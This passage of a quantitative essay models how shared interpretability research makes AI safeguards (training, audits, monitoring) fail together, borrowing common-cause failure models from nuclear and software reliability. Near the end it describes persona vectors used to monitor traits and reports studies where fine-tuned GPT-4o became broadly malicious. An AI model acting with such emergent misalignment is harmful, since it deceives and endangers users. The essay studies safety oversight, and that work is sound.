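Alpha factors borrowed from other fields, such as medicine or materials science, would be a weak guide to AI audits. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause Failure Events*, O’Connor and Mosleh list as a weakness of such models the assumption that the ratio of joint to single failures carries over from one setting to another. Data from American reactors show that alpha factors vary widely even within one industry. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares starting estimates for separate types of component with generic ones. For pumps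 and generators, the alpha factors for joint failures are 40 to 70 per cent lower than the generic values, while for strainers they are two to three times higher.

### Shocks and uptake

The binomial failure rate model starts from the shared cause instead of the number of components that fail. Shocks strike the whole system at random, and each shock causes each component to fail with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. Components can also fail on their own. The statistician Corwin Atwood generalised the model by adding *lethal* shocks, which cause every component to fail.

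Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, converted published alpha factors for emergency diesel generators into this form. In their group of four generators, ordinary shocks arrive 8.7 times per 100,000 hours and fail each generator with probability 0.49, while lethal shocks arrive 0.2 times. On these figures, a shared cause that settles the outcome for all four generators is rare even for hardware, and most shared causes only raise the odds of failure. But Picoco and Rychkov got these numbers by solving four equations for four unknowns, so the fit doesn't test whether shocks really work this way. Their simulation of ten million 24-hour periods returned roughly the same values, which confirms the program and the conversion.

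The running example mirrors this model exactly. For each safeguard that would otherwise have failed, the research result has probability ρ = 1 − b/a of rescuing it. Here ρ = 0.5, which lowers the failure probability from a = 0.4 to b = 0.2. The counterpart of a lethal shock would be a result that made every safeguard certain to hold, which is the event S of the mirrored beta factor.

Up to now a delivered result has reached every safeguard. In practice the team that trains the model may adopt a finding that the auditors never read, or cannot afford to use. *Uptake* is the probability that a delivered result is actually built into a given safeguard. With an uptake of 0.8, a safeguard's failure probability once the research has delivered is

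0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24,

and the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.24³ + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.0389 instead of 0.036.

That calculation treats uptake as three separate decisions. If one manager decides for all three teams, a delivered result reaches all of them with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2. This is equivalent to lowering the delivery probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and the risk is 0.0416. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.32 in both cases, but the single decision raises the risk almost twice as much. Modelers who use one uptake number should therefore also state who decides.

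The mirrored shock model can also account for the invented counts of 12, 5 and 3. Suppose some advances are general and improve each safeguard independently with probability u, while others are aimed at a single safeguard. The five double and three triple improvements fit if u is about 0.64 and there were about 11 general advances. About three of those would have improved only one safeguard, and fewer than one would have improved none. The other nine single improvements would come from the targeted advances. Here too, three counts determine three unknowns, so other explanations could fit equally well.

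Picoco and Rychkov were mainly interested in timing. Generators that suffer the same shock can stop at different times, so the simulation draws a new failure time for each one after the shock. Research results probably also reach different safeguards at different times. If a result reaches training quickly but monitoring only after two years, a dangerous model that appears in the first year is subject to improved training but old monitoring. Uptake therefore depends on the date for which the analyst calculates the risk.

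### Networks with explicit causes

Kelly and colleagues model two diesel generators with a network that includes the cause of a failure, which a simple count leaves out. After the first generator fails, an analyst using alpha factors gives the other a failure probability of 0.03 if the cause could be shared and 0.0049 if not. In the illustrative network, the probability is between 0.0062 and 0.0095, depending on the cause that investigators find. Kelly and colleagues complain that risk analysts have long told engineers that common-cause failure matters without being able to tell them where to direct their efforts. A funder who knew only that 15 per cent of advances help every safeguard would likewise not know where to direct funding.

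When the shared parent is a research result, the analyst can apply the network's noisy-OR rule, which lets causes act independently, in two ways. A fault tree treats the missing result as a cause of failure, which makes the safeguard fail in a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise hold. The analyst can instead treat the delivered result as a cause of success, which makes the safeguard hold in half of the cases where it would otherwise fail. With one line of research, both versions give a failure probability of 0.4 without the result and 0.2 with it.

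With two lines of research, the two versions of the rule give different results. Suppose a theory of how training shapes goals and a theory of how networks store knowledge would each, without the other, cut the failure probability from 0.4 to 0.2. If delivered results cause success, having both leaves a failure probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. If missing results cause failure, the safeguard holds with probability 0.8 when one result is missing and 0.6 when both are, so each missing result must lower that probability by a quarter. The safeguard would then hold with probability 0.8 / 0.75 = 1.07 when neither was missing, which is impossible. An analyst with several substantial lines of research should therefore model them as causes of success. If two results are useful only in combination, neither version of the rule works, and the analyst has to fill in the whole probability table.

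O’Connor and Mosleh's General Dependency Model separates things that the other models merge. For each cause of failure it has three numbers:

- the *cause condition probability*, which is the chance that a harmful condition, such as a maintenance error or an overheated room, exists at a component;
- the *fragility*, which is the chance that the component fails under that condition;
- the *coupling strength* η, which is the chance that a condition at one component is also present at the others because they share its source.

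The model assigns fragility to each component separately, so it can link components of different kinds. A generator and a pump in the same room are exposed to the same heat, but one may withstand it better. O'Connor and Mosleh apply the model to a cooling system with two generators and three pumps that share some rooms, staff and procedures. Treating the components as independent gives a failure probability of 0.00005. The network gives 0.0002, which rises to 0.04 once one particular pump has failed. O'Connor and Mosleh leave quantifying the network to a future paper, so these figures illustrate the method more than they support it.

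All three numbers have a counterpart for research. The condition is now a useful one. It holds when the team behind a safeguard has the understanding it needs, which has a probability of 0.5. Fragility becomes receptiveness, the probability, also 0.5, that this understanding makes a safeguard work when it would otherwise fail. Coupling strength measures how much the teams rely on the same source for their understanding.

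If η = 1, the teams all depend on one research programme, and the risk is 0.036, as before. If η = 0, each team depends on its own project, and the risk is 0.027. If η = 0.8, the common programme delivers with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases, each team has a one-in-six chance of succeeding on its own, so each safeguard fails with probability 0.367. The risk is therefore 0.4 × 0.2³ + 0.6 × 0.367³ = 0.0328. Lowering the coupling leaves each team's overall chance of success at 0.5, unlike lowering uptake, which reduces it.

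The shock and cause-based models suit research best because they let a result improve a safeguard without perfecting it. Nothing known about interpretability or the science of deep learning suggests that a finding would make an audit infallible. These models can also represent separately whether the research produced a result, whether anybody used it and how much it helped, which a funder, a manager and an engineer can influence respectively.

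This model needs more parameters, and some of them cannot be estimated separately from outcomes alone. For example, an uptake of 0.8 with b = 0.2 gives the same failure probability, 0.24, as full uptake of a weaker result. In O’Connor and Mosleh's model, likewise, failure records determine only two combinations of the three parameters for each cause, so the remaining information has to come from engineering judgement, a further model or an assumption such as η = 1. Separating uptake from b is worthwhile only if someone has independent evidence about one of them or could act to change it.

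Idaho National Laboratory considered the General Dependency Model for the NRC's plant models and decided against it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian network is well suited to assessing events, but they judge the software, data collection and links to existing fault trees too demanding. The software objection hardly applies to a network with three safeguards and one research node, but the data objection does apply, and it is more serious for AI than for pumps. Their report also gives the same estimator for coupling strength and cause condition probability, although the text describes different counts for the two, so anyone implementing the model should check the definitions.

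### Alpha factors for separate causes

The laboratory preferred a compromise now known as the Causal Alpha Factor Method, which keeps the counts but sorts them by cause. For each cause i, αₖ,ᵢ is the fraction of events due to that cause that have k failures. The weight γᵢ is the cause's share of all events, and summing γᵢαₖ,ᵢ over all causes gives the ordinary αₖ.

Applied to the 20 invented advances, the method might show that eight were foundational and 12 were not. If one of the foundational advances improved a single safeguard, four improved two and three improved three, α₃ for that group is 3/8, or 0.375. If 11 of the other advances improved one safeguard and the remaining one improved two, their α₃ is zero. The pooled value is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.15, which is too low for the foundational advances and too high for the others.

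Real data show similar contrasts. For motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a generic α₂ of 0.011 and an environmental α₂ of 0.035. Heat or debris evidently affects several pumps at once more often than wear does.

*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines how well the method works after several years of development. The reviewers come from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Several of their findings would apply equally to a count of research advances.

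Wishart and colleagues mainly object that the database allows only one cause per event. They repeat an example in which a pump fails because of high humidity. The moisture came from a steam leak, but it reached the controls only because maintenance staff had not sealed a cabinet. The database would record one proximate cause and omit the rest of the chain. An improved audit may likewise result from a combination of new theory, better tools and extra staff, and a table with one column for "cause" would include only one of them. Wishart and colleagues suggest assigning weights to the causes, such as one half to wear and one half to maintenance. They also found events for which the joint record listed a different cause from the records of the single failures.

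The category of events with an unknown cause contains two joint failures and 437.6 single ones (analysts can count doubtful events as fractions). Taken literally, these counts imply that unknown causes almost never affect two components. The reviewers think it more likely that analysts investigate joint failures harder or have fuller descriptions of them, so few remain unexplained. A history of research would probably have the same bias, because historians write at length about results that changed several fields but may never name the origin of a modest gain in one monitoring tool.

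Finally, there is too little data for so many categories. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor (usually the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median) above 20, and one in twenty has one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would treat any value with an error factor above 20 as undetermined, drop it, and use methods such as expert elicitation if someone still needs a number.

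The method's developers, Ma and colleagues from Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the University of California, are also cautious. They still see a use for the causal factors in assessing particular events, but they consider the uncertainties larger than for alpha factors based on component type, and prefer the component-based factors for now. The regulator's side and the industry's side thus presented similar doubts at the same conference, although they often disagree about how severely to judge an incident. A few dozen research advances will not support a finer classification if decades of reactor records cannot support five categories of cause.

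### Shared success in other fields

Oil exploration already has a model of shared success. Petroleum geologists commonly split a prospect's chance of containing oil into factors shared across an area and factors specific to the prospect. If no rock in the area ever generated oil, every prospect there is dry, but even if some rock did, each prospect still needs its own trap and seal.

Suppose the area has working source rock with probability 0.5 and, if it does, each prospect succeeds with probability 0.4. Each prospect then has an overall chance of success of 0.2. One dry well lowers the chance for the next prospect to 0.15, and one discovery raises it to 0.4 because it proves that the source rock works. The probability that three wells all come up dry is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.61, compared with 0.51 if the wells were independent.

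The source rock is a shared parent, like the research node, but the two differ in how much they determine the outcomes that depend on them.

| Model | Chance of success with the shared factor | Chance of success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil prospect | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safeguard, mirrored beta factor with β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Safeguard, running example | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Source rock is necessary but not sufficient for oil, the event S is sufficient but not necessary, and foundational research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful audit. A geologist who strikes oil therefore knows that source rock is present. A developer whose audit works has learned little about whether the research succeeded, because audits often work without it.

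Models of loan defaults are closer in this respect. In a common type, borrowers default independently given the state of the economy. A good year lowers every borrower's probability of default without guaranteeing that anyone repays. However, developers of AI safeguards have no equivalent of the many loans that lenders can compare over many years.

### Where the mirror fails

Unlike a shock, a research result usually lasts. After a shock, engineers repair the generators, and the next shock is a new event. Once developers understand how networks form goals, they can use that understanding on every later model, at least until architectures change so much that it no longer applies.

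This affects any calculation that covers more than one dangerous model. Suppose ten of them appear in succession, and the safeguards' failures are independent from one model to the next once the state of the research is fixed. If the state of the research were drawn afresh for each model, the chance of at least one harm would be 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or 0.31. If the same state holds for all ten, the chance is 0.28, which is the average of 0.08 if the research has delivered and 0.48 if it has not. The General Dependency Model can partly represent this, because its cause conditions can persist. The 2021 report by Ma and colleagues gives the example of a condition that lasts 100 days in a model whose basic period is 24 hours. An analyst who counted those 100 periods as 100 independent observations would be far too confident, as would one who counted ten successful models built on one theory as ten independent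 observations.

Failure ratios also get their meaning from repetition. American reactors had 164 recorded common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020, a period one year shorter. Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that estimates will become harder to make as the numbers fall. A particular piece of foundational research succeeds once or not at all, so its r is a judgement about a single case. Every model described here raises the question of how to make that judgement from sparse data.

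Wishart and colleagues make a related argument about events caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, where the share of joint failures is about ten times the average. They want to exclude these events from the ratios because analysts can identify the cause and model its consequences directly. The same reasoning favours an explicit node for a research programme with a start date, a budget and known users.

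Engineers usually apply ratio models to similar components. The NRC describes the members of a common-cause group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Training, audits and monitoring may share a developer, but they do different jobs at different times. A new finding could greatly improve audits and monitoring without changing training.

If b were 0.4 for training and 0.1 for each of the others, the average would still be 0.2. The risk would be 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.034, close to the original 0.036, because most of the risk comes from the case where the research has not delivered. The average would mislead a developer far more about which safeguard to rely on after the result arrives, because training would fail four times as often as either of the others.

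## How the shared node changes the computed risk reduction

If three separate projects, each with a 0.5 probability of delivering, replace the shared research node, each safeguard's marginal failure probability (averaged over whether its research delivers) stays at 0.3. The computed risk changes only because the dependence between the safeguards changes.

| | Redundant arrangement | Series arrangement |
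|---|---|---|
| Risk without research | 0.064 | 0.784 |
| Risk with one shared node | 0.036 (44% lower) | 0.636 (19% lower) |
| Risk with three separate nodes | 0.027 (58% lower) | 0.657 (16% lower) |

An analyst who treats the safeguards' improvements as independent overstates the benefit of the research if the safeguards back one another up, and slightly understates it if any single failure is enough to cause harm.

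| Safeguards that fail | One shared node | Three separate nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.343 |
| One | 0.408 | 0.441 |
| Two | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| Three | 0.036 | 0.027 |

In each column, an average of 0.9 safeguards fail. The shared node raises both the probability that all three hold and the probability that all three fail, and most of the increase comes from the case with exactly one failure. Harm occurs only in the last row if the safeguards are redundant, and in every row but the first if they are in series.

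### The size of the gap

For two safeguards the gap has a simple formula. Let F₁ and F₂ equal 1 if the safeguard in question fails and 0 if it holds. The probability that both fail, minus the product of their marginal probabilities, is their covariance. Huseby and Dahl (2017), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, prove a lemma that splits any covariance by a third variable. With R as the third variable, and E for the expected value, it reads

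Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | R)] + Cov(E[F₁ | R], E[F₂ | R]).

The rest takes three steps:

1. For a given R the failures are independent, so the first term is zero.
2. The expected value of Fᵢ for a given R is aᵢ − (aᵢ − bᵢ)R, which equals aᵢ without the result and bᵢ with it.
3. Constants do not affect a covariance and multipliers move to the front, so the second term is (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) times the variance of R. For a variable that is 1 with probability r and otherwise 0, the variance is r(1 − r).

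The gap is therefore

r(1 − r)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂).

In the running example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01, so two safeguards fail together with probability 0.10 instead of 0.09. With three redundant safeguards, each of the three pairs adds 0.01 times the 0.3 probability that the remaining safeguard fails. That makes 0.009, the whole difference between 0.027 and 0.036. In the series arrangement each pair adds 0.01 × 0.7 to the probability that all three hold, which lowers the risk by 0.021. (If r is not one half, a small extra term appears in both calculations.)

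The correlation between two of these failures is only 0.048, where 1 would mean they always coincide. An analyst comparing the records of two safeguards would need well over a thousand independent observations to detect a correlation this small, yet it makes a triple failure a third more likely.

In the formula, the dependence comes from uncertainty about whether the research will succeed. It vanishes if either success or failure is certain, and it is greatest at r = 0.5. It also grows with the size of the result's effect on the safeguards. If a were 0.55 and b were 0.05, each safeguard would still fail with probability 0.3, but all three would fail together with probability 0.083, about three times the probability if they were independent. An analyst who assumed independence would report an 84 per cent cut in risk, whereas the calculation with the shared node gives 50 per cent.

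In the redundant arrangement, the problem remains even with more reliable safeguards. Dividing a and b by ten makes every risk in that arrangement a thousand times smaller but leaves the reductions at 44 and 58 per cent. In the series arrangement, the two models give nearly equal results after the same change, 0.0870 with the shared node and 0.0873 without it.

Software engineers met the same difficulty when separate teams wrote several versions of one program. If each of three versions fails on one demand in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three fail together on one demand in a million. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that refuted the independence assumption for one population of programs. Pairs of versions failed together far more often than independence implied, though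 far less often than a single version failed on average.

Eckhardt and Lee explained how versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate. On any one demand the versions fail independently, but some demands are harder than others, and a hard demand raises the failure probability of every version. The running example has the same mathematics, with the state of the research in place of the demand. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude from such findings that assessors can't assume software versions fail independently, and that they have to estimate the actual dependence, which is hard.

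### A theorem about the direction of the error

The size of the gap depends on the numbers, but its direction does not, as long as the research never makes a safeguard worse. This follows from a theorem that three mathematicians developed at Boeing in the 1960s. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, call random variables T₁, …, Tₙ *associated* if

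Cov[f(T₁, …, Tₙ), g(T₁, …, Tₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the variables increases. For associated variables X₁, …, Xₙ that take only the values 0 and 1, they prove two inequalities:

P(all Xᵢ = 1) ≥ P(X₁ = 1) × … × P(Xₙ = 1),

P(all Xᵢ = 0) ≥ P(X₁ = 0) × … × P(Xₙ = 0).

Their report covers only variables with finitely many possible values, which is enough for the networks here. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), the journal paper that followed, drops that restriction.

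Two of the theorem's supporting results remove the need to test every pair of functions in the definition. Independent variables are always associated, and so are non-decreasing functions of associated variables. In the running example's fault tree, the basic events are independent and none of them can turn a failing safeguard into a working one, so the three safeguard failures are associated.

If Xᵢ = 1 means a failure, the first inequality applies to the AND gate. All the safeguards fail together at least as often as they would if they were independent, so the true risk is at least as high as the risk computed by assuming independence. The second inequality applies to the OR gate, where all the safeguards work at the same time at least as often as they would if they were independent, so the true risk is at most the computed risk. Huseby and Dahl warn that the error in the redundant case,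 the AND gate, can have serious consequences because the analyst believes the system is more reliable than it is.

The condition that research never does harm is essential. Suppose a result lowered the audit's failure probability from 0.4 to 0.2 but raised monitoring's from 0.2 to 0.4. The gap formula then gives −0.01, and the two safeguards fail together with probability 0.08 instead of the 0.09 expected under independence. Littlewood and Miller showed that separately developed software versions can likewise have negatively correlated failures, if the situations that are hard for one version are easy for another. Relying on this would be unwise, because *Reasoning about epistemic uncertainty* (2013), a paper on the reliability of two-channel systems, reports that it is possible in theory but that there is no known way to claim it with high confidence in a particular case.

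Marginal probabilities and association together confine the risk to a range, which Huseby and Dahl derive for any system, but they do not fix the size of the gap. For three redundant safeguards that each fail with probability 0.3, the risk ranges from 0.027 if the failures are independent to 0.3 if they always coincide. For the series arrangement, independence gives the highest risk, and the range is from 0.3 to 0.657.

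Such ranges become very wide as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001 if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. The running example's risk of 0.036 is near the independent end of its range because the missing result only raises each safeguard's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.4. But with ten safeguards instead of three, the risk with the shared node would be 0.000052, about nine times the 0.0000059 under independence.

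### Shared success and shared failure as one distribution

With the marginal probabilities held fixed, redundant safeguards are less safe when they share a cause than when they are independent, because they are all weak together if the result that would strengthen them is not achieved. The term "common-cause success" may suggest the opposite.

Common-cause success and common-cause failure can therefore describe the same joint distribution. Each of the eight combinations of safeguards holding and failing has the same probability whether the model treats the delivered result as a shared cause of success or the missing result as a shared cause of failure. Outcome data can't distinguish the two descriptions, and the choice affects only how easily the analyst can extend the model. But a model that includes both a research node and a separate common-cause term for the lack of the same understanding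 counts the dependence twice.

Whether the shared node looks good or bad depends on the baseline. It cuts the redundant risk from 0.064 to 0.036 compared with doing no research, but that is still a third higher than the risk with three separate projects, each as likely to succeed as the shared one. The second comparison is often hypothetical, since three such projects may not exist.

Salako and Strigini describe a similar trade-off in software. Correcting an error in the specification removes a likely cause of faults from every version, but the correction may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Such shared influences can lower each version's failure probability while raising the chance that the others fail when one does. The developers of the Boeing 777 decided against diverse application software, arguing that isolating the teams would hamper communication. Salako and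 Strigini reply that allowing some communication between diverse teams may work better than either complete isolation or no diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the corresponding trade-off in debugging, which makes individual versions more reliable but may also make them more alike.

In the running example, where the safeguards back one another up, three separate projects would match the shared programme if each delivered with probability 0.35. Each safeguard would then fail with probability 0.33, and all three would fail with probability 0.33³, or about 0.036. In the series arrangement, each project would need a delivery probability of 0.57. Dependence therefore makes the risk reduction smaller where safeguards back one another up, but a moderate advantage in the shared programme's delivery probability outweighs this.

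### A ceiling on the expected reduction

Let A be the risk without the research result and B the risk with it. The shared node gives

risk = (1 − r) × A + r × B.

B cannot be negative, so the expected risk is at least (1 − r) × A, which means it can fall by at most the fraction r. If r = 0.5 and the discovery would make every safeguard infallible, the expected risk is still 0.032, half the original, because there is a 50% chance that the discovery is never made and the safeguards stay as weak as before.

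The independent model's 58 per cent reduction exceeds this 50 per cent limit because the model assumes three separate projects, each with its own chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. If every result were perfect, one success would be enough to protect a redundant system, and the expected risk would fall by 87.5 per cent. An analyst who reports 58 per cent for one research programme in effect credits it with some of the benefit of two further attempts.

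Reviewers can use this ceiling as a quick test that requires only two numbers. If the percentage reduction in a risk model is larger than the probability that the research delivers, the model omits the link between the safeguards or contains some other mistake. Passing the test proves little, because a model that treats the safeguards as independent can be wrong and still stay under the ceiling, as it always does in the series arrangement. There, perfect results from three separate projects would reduce the risk by only 38 per cent, since all three would have to deliver, while a perfect shared result would reduce it by 50 per cent.

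The actual reduction is r × (1 − B/A). In the redundant arrangement, B is one eighth of A, so the reduction is 87.5 per cent of its ceiling, r. Making the result stronger by halving b again, to 0.1, would increase the expected reduction only from 44 to 49 per cent, whereas raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase it to 52.5 per cent. In the series arrangement, halving b has the larger effect, increasing the reduction from 19 to 33 per cent, while raising r to 0.6 increases it only to 23 per cent.

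The ceiling applies to the average reduction calculated before the outcome is known. If the research succeeds, the redundant risk falls to 0.008, a reduction of 87.5 per cent. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that unsuccessful research leaves the safeguards unchanged, but research may produce a partial answer. If the probabilities of full, partial and no success were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and partial success lowered each failure probability to 0.3, the risk would be 0.0286. That is a reduction of 55 per cent, and the new ceiling would be 70 per cent, the probability that the research yields anything useful.

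Incomplete uptake can lower the maximum risk reduction. If a single manager's decision reduces the effective delivery probability to 0.4, the risk can fall by at most 40 per cent.

### Improving the safeguards together and one at a time

When the result is certain to arrive (r = 1), another comparison is between the gain from improving all three safeguards together and the sum of the gains from improving each one alone. Dependence doesn't affect this comparison, because R no longer varies.

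In the redundant arrangement, improving one safeguard lowers the risk from 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, a reduction of 0.032. Three such reductions add up to 0.096, which exceeds the entire baseline risk, but improving all three safeguards together reduces the risk by only 0.056. In the series arrangement, improving one safeguard reduces the risk by 0.072. Three such reductions add up to 0.216, less than the 0.296 reduction from improving all three together.

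| Improvement | Gain, redundant | Gain, series |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Second safeguard | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Third safeguard | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| All three | 0.056 | 0.296 |

In a redundant system, a better audit prevents harm only when training and monitoring would both have failed. Improving those two makes such cases rarer, so the better audit prevents harm less often and the improvements are *substitutes*. In a series system, harm occurs if any one safeguard fails, so a better audit helps only when training and monitoring both work. Improving them makes such cases more common, so the better audit prevents harm more often and the improvements are *complements*.

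Reliability engineers have a measure for this, the *joint reliability importance* of two components. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, give the formula

The joint reliability importance of components i and j is P(system works | both work) − P(system works | only i works) − P(system works | only j works) + P(system works | neither works).

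Under Hagstrom's definition, the two components are substitutes if the measure is zero or negative and complements if it is zero or positive. Before the research arrives, the redundant arrangement works whenever the audit or monitoring works. If neither does, it works only if training holds, which has probability 0.6. The measure is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. The series arrangement works with probability 0.6 if both the audit and monitoring work, and cannot work otherwise, so the measure is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6.

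These values also give the size of the interaction. Each safeguard's failure probability falls by 0.2, so the interaction in the redundant arrangement is 0.2 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.016. Improving the audit and monitoring together gains 0.048, which is 0.016 less than the sum of their separate gains, 0.064. In the series arrangement the interaction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, so the joint gain is 0.024 more than the sum of the separate gains.

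An analyst who has only the separate results should multiply them instead of adding. In the redundant arrangement, each improvement halves the risk. In the series arrangement, each improvement multiplies the probability that everything holds by 0.8/0.6, so three raise it from 0.216 to 0.512. Both calculations assume a fixed state of the research, so if r is below 1, the analyst has to do them separately for each state and then average the results.

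The substitution between gains also explains why independence is too optimistic for redundant safeguards. As all three failure probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.2, the redundant risk falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so its curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints. With the shared node, the risk is the average of the endpoints, 0.036, which is on the line. In the independent model, the risk is the point on the curve at the average failure probability, 0.3, which gives 0.027. *Jensen's inequality* guarantees that, for any curve of this shape, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. The series risk curves the other way, so the inequality reverses.

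In nuclear risk analysis, *state-of-knowledge correlation* is the dependence that arises when uncertainty about one quantity affects several inputs at once. Deng (2018) observes that when the analyst leaves out this correlation, putting the mean of every parameter into a nuclear risk model gives roughly the true mean risk. R creates the same kind of correlation, because nobody knows whether all three failure probabilities will be 0.4 or 0.2.

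### The value of a higher delivery probability

The two models also differ in how much the risk falls when the delivery probability r increases by 0.1. With the shared node, risk falls linearly as r rises, so the reduction is always one tenth of the full reduction. If there are three separate projects instead, the reduction depends on the starting value of r.

| Rise in r | Redundant, shared | Redundant, separate | Series, shared | Series, separate |
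|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.0056 | 0.0091 | 0.0296 | 0.0223 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 | 0.0296 | 0.0302 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0026 | 0.0296 | 0.0374 |

The models agree at r = 0 and r = 1, where nothing is uncertain, so they assign the same total value to raising r from 0 to 1. For redundant safeguards, the independent model assigns too much of that value to the early increases in r. It overstates the value of a small chance of success by 63 per cent and understates the value of the last step towards certainty by more than half.

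The error changes direction at r = 0.47. Above that point, the independent model understates the value of a further increase in the probability of delivery, although it still overstates the total benefit of the research. A funder could therefore overrate a programme that is more likely than not to succeed, yet be too reluctant to make its success more certain.

### A system with both kinds of gate

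Most real systems combine redundant and series parts. Suppose monitoring can catch only users who misuse the model, while training and the audit back each other up against a model that causes harm on its own. If both dangers are present, harm occurs when monitoring fails or when training and the audit both fail. In the fault tree, the failures of training and the audit feed into an AND gate, and the output of that gate feeds into an OR gate together with the failure of monitoring.

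If every safeguard fails with probability p, the risk for a given state of the research is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − p²).

The risk is 0.496 without the result and 0.232 with it, so the model with the shared node gives an average of 0.364. The independent model, with p = 0.3, gives 0.363. The two are close because the effects of dependence nearly cancel. Dependence between training and the audit adds 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to the risk, while dependence between monitoring and each of the other two removes 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.006 in total.

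That close agreement depends on the numbers chosen. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the model with the shared node gives 0.620 and the model that assumes independence gives 0.625, so even the direction of the error has changed. Huseby and Dahl conclude that an analyst cannot know in advance which way a wrong assumption of independence will distort the result for an arbitrary structure, and they therefore call the assumption dangerous.

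The association theorem still lets the analyst confine the risk to between 0.30 and 0.51 from the marginal probabilities alone. If the analyst also knows the probability that training and the audit fail together, a bound that Esary and colleagues derive from the system's minimal cut sets is much tighter. It treats the cut sets as independent of each other but keeps the dependence within each one. Monitoring holds with probability 0.7, and training and the audit avoid a joint failure with probability 0.90, so the risk is at most 1 − 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.37, close to the true figure of 0.364. The bound is tight here because the dependence is weak. Esary and colleagues caution that it can be a poor approximation if several components can fail at the same instant.

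In this system, the gain from improving all three safeguards also equals the sum of their separate gains, again by coincidence. When delivery is certain, improving monitoring alone gains 0.168, and improving training or the audit alone gains 0.048. These add up to 0.264, which is also the gain from improving all three. *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* examines the interaction measure in systems that combine series and parallel arrangements, and in this system the measure's sign differs from pair to pair. Training and the audit are substitutes. Improving both gains 0.072, but their separate gains add up to 0.096, so the sum would overstate by a third the value of research that reached only those two. Training and monitoring are complements. Improving both gains 0.232, but their separate gains add up to 0.216, so the sum would understate by 7 per cent the value of research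 that reached only those two.

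## Evidence that one line of basic research improves several safeguards

Every calculation so far has depended on the assumption that the three arrows from R belong in the network. An arrow belongs there only if the research result would make the safeguard it points to fail less often, which is an empirical question. Most of the relevant studies are interpretability studies from 2025 and 2026.

Such a study is easy to cite for more than it supports. The weakest claim is that people have used one finding in several safeguards, which shows little beyond uptake. A stronger claim is that the finding improves each safeguard over a simpler method. The inequality b < a expresses this claim, because developers without the finding would still use the best simple alternative. The strongest claim is that the finding lowers the failure rate in the cases that could lead to catastrophe. The running example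 needs this claim because its failure probabilities apply only when a dangerous model exists.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated benefit of the research. Suppose audits now fail with probability 0.4, a cheap prompting tool would lower this to 0.25, and an interpretability tool would lower it to 0.2. The research then reduces the failure probability by 0.05 compared with the prompting tool, not by the 0.2 found by comparing it with current audits. If the same were true of training and monitoring, the shared node would cut the risk by 24 per cent instead of 44.

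A missing arrow matters less in the redundant arrangement. The risk is 0.064 if R has no effect on any safeguard, 0.048 if it improves one, 0.040 if it improves two and 0.036 if it improves all three, so most of the benefit requires only one real arrow. R makes the safeguards dependent on each other only if at least two arrows are real. With one arrow, the shared node and the separate projects give the same risk.

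### Persona directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and have found that some concepts correspond to directions in that space.

Chen and colleagues used this to build *persona vectors*, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The method starts from a plain-language description of a character trait, collects activations for two contrasting groups of responses, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Subtracting a multiple of the resulting vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait, which could undo personality changes that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait. The same finding therefore has two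 uses, but neither shows that the vector works better than, say, a second model that grades the first one's answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared an internal signal with a behavioural test. They built on work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. The OpenAI team got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects.

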